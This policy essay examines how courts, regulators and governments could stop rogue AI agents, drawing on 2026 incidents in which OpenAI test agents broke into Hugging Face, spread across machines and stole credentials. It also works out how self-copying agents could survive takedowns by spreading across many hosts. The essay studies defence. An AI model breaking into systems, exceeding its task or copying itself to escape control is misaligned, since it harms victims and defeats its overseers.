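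Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes three scenarios. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user is responsible and the agent is just a tool. If the user gives vague instructions, responsibility depends on whether the user could have foreseen the break-in. In the hardest scenario, that of a rogue agent, nobody intended or expected the break-in, so criminal intent is difficult to prove. The firm adds that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the answer. A lawyer for Hugging Face would certainly point to the alert of 27 June.

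Both pieces appeared just before the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. That decision holds the user responsible for an assistant's access. The ruling may help victims of a company's internal tests, because the company set the task and there is no separate user to blame. It may hurt victims of an attack by a commercial agent whose customer asked for something harmless, because the developer can blame the customer, who can say he never intended the attack.

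A plaintiff who mainly wants the agent stopped has other options. Negligence doesn't require intent, and Microsoft has used it successfully in botnet cases. California now generally bars defendants from escaping civil liability just because an AI system acted autonomously. Notice should also help, because a company that has been told its agent is inside the victim's network can hardly claim that further access is an accident. A victim who can identify the company should therefore write to it at once, even while preparing a lawsuit.

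Warrants may be harder to get, because they depend on a crime. If no human intended the access, a judge might ask what the crime was. This probably wouldn't matter at the start of an investigation. The Hugging Face break-in looked like an ordinary attack, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known otherwise. A judge would have more reason to doubt that there was a crime after a developer explained that the access was an accident, but by then the developer should be helping to stop the agent.

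In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't fill this gap, because only Congress can change the act.

### Why copies change the odds

Suppose 20 copies of a model are running on 20 unrelated hosts, and each host has a 95% chance of being cleared. The chance of clearing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average one copy would still be running.

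| Number of hosts | Chance of clearing all, at 95% each | Chance of clearing all, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

To have a 90% chance of clearing all 20 hosts, the authorities would need a 99.5% chance of success with each one. That is a very high success rate for a process that depends on hosting companies in different countries responding to email.

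A botnet takedown can succeed without reaching every infected computer. One that has lost its command server can't do much, so police who free 95% of the victims have done well. A complete copy of an AI agent might be able to keep running on its own and make more copies, so removing 95% of the copies might only delay the agent's spread.

The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they often won't be. If all 20 copies run at one hosting company, a single order reaches either all of them or none, and the chance of success stays near 95%. The same applies if the copies all rely on one account or one server that investigators can find. But if five of them are in a country that ignores foreign courts, those five will probably all survive. Investigators should look for whatever the copies have in common before asking for an order.

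A second attempt also helps a great deal if the surviving copies haven't spread. If each again has a 95% chance of being cleared, the chance that all 20 are gone after two rounds is about 95%. But if one survivor has moved to 20 new hosts before the second round, the chance of clearing them all is back to 36%. The time between rounds therefore matters more than it does against a booter, and a gap of several months would be far too long.

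None of the 2026 incidents tested whether a court-ordered seizure would stop a rogue AI agent. Anthropic found no case in which a model had copied itself out of its test environment, and OpenAI's report describes agents stealing other people's data and credentials but no copies of the models running elsewhere. The closest thing to a test was OpenAI's search for versions of its own research model. OpenAI missed one version for several days, even though it was on the company's own machines and the search involved no foreign provider or judge.

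### How much of the botnet record carries over

Providers' willingness to help against botnets should also extend to rogue agents. OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the package program, worked together without a court order. OpenAI also had the agents' files removed from a storage service the agents had been using through someone else's account. Most hosting companies have no more reason to protect a rogue agent than a botnet, and somewhat less if nobody is paying for the hosting.

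Courts can act quickly on a well-prepared application, and one warrant can cover machines across the United States. Because this procedure is already in use, a government facing its first serious case of a rogue AI agent would have draft orders, contacts at registries, and law enforcement agents who have removed software from thousands of computers.

The things that make a takedown last apply poorly to a rogue AI agent, because police can't arrest it and it may have no customers to lose. Fear of prosecution can still influence the person who runs the agent, but this only helps if that person controls it.

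Speed is another problem. The agents inside Hugging Face built a command channel and spread to other machines the same day they first ran commands there. A procedure that takes a week to add a new domain to an order would always be behind. An order against such an agent should let the plaintiff send new addresses directly to providers. A court monitor should check the addresses soon afterwards, because working that fast also makes mistakes more likely.

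The agents in these incidents also made mistakes that a professional criminal would have avoided. They left thousands of log entries, stored files where investigators could open them and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until they set off an alarm. They were trying to pass a test, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they were trying to survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents like these from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to control it. It recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and progressively stronger measures for adversarial cases.

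Court orders don't fit that scheme well. They are too slow to act as a circuit breaker, and most accidents won't require a court order because the developer or operator will cooperate. Against an adversarial system, they would be one of the milder measures, useful while the system still depends on a few identifiable companies. The procedure is probably most useful between those two cases, when an open-weight model is running on a handful of servers and its operator is careless, unreachable or criminal.

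### Powers that don't start with a lawsuit

A regulator can act without proving that anyone committed a crime. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market. For a dangerous commercial model, such a restriction could be more effective than any seizure, because it applies to the developer and covers every customer in the EU.

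The procedure is a poor way to stop an agent that is already causing harm. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so keeping it off the market would have changed nothing. A restriction would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The procedure is more useful before any harm occurs, because it gives developers a reason to improve their monitoring and containment.

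*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill is more direct than a court-ordered seizure, since it would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models. OpenAI already had the means to stop its test in July but did not decide to do so early enough. A legal duty to have a switch would help more if it came with a deadline for using it, like OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, and a deadline for telling victims, which would have helped the Australian government.

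Governments would also need to know whose agent they were dealing with. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. In the Hugging Face case, attribution took nine days from the break-in, even though both companies were American and willing to talk. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company or a foreign military, a phone call might not have been enough to identify their owner.

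#### RAND's last-resort options

If copies were running all over the world and threatened a catastrophe, no set of court orders would be likely to reach them all. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures for that situation, also for RAND:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion at high altitude would damage electronics over a very large area.
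- **A global internet shutdown.** Copies could no longer communicate with one another or reach new machines.
- **Specialised AI tools.** Defenders would release narrow AI systems built to counter the rogue one.

Vermeer chose options that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. That is a large advantage over a takedown, which can fail if a single registry refuses.

The first two, a pulse and a worldwide internet shutdown, would do far more harm to bystanders than the No-IP outage did. They would disrupt hospitals, power grids and payments, and disable many of the tools that defenders need to find the remaining copies. A shutdown wouldn't delete the copies, so they could resume once the connections came back. The third option is less destructive, but it means sending autonomous software onto other people's computers without their consent. Edgar objected to a much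 milder version of this, the FBI's clean-up of home routers, even though judges had approved it.
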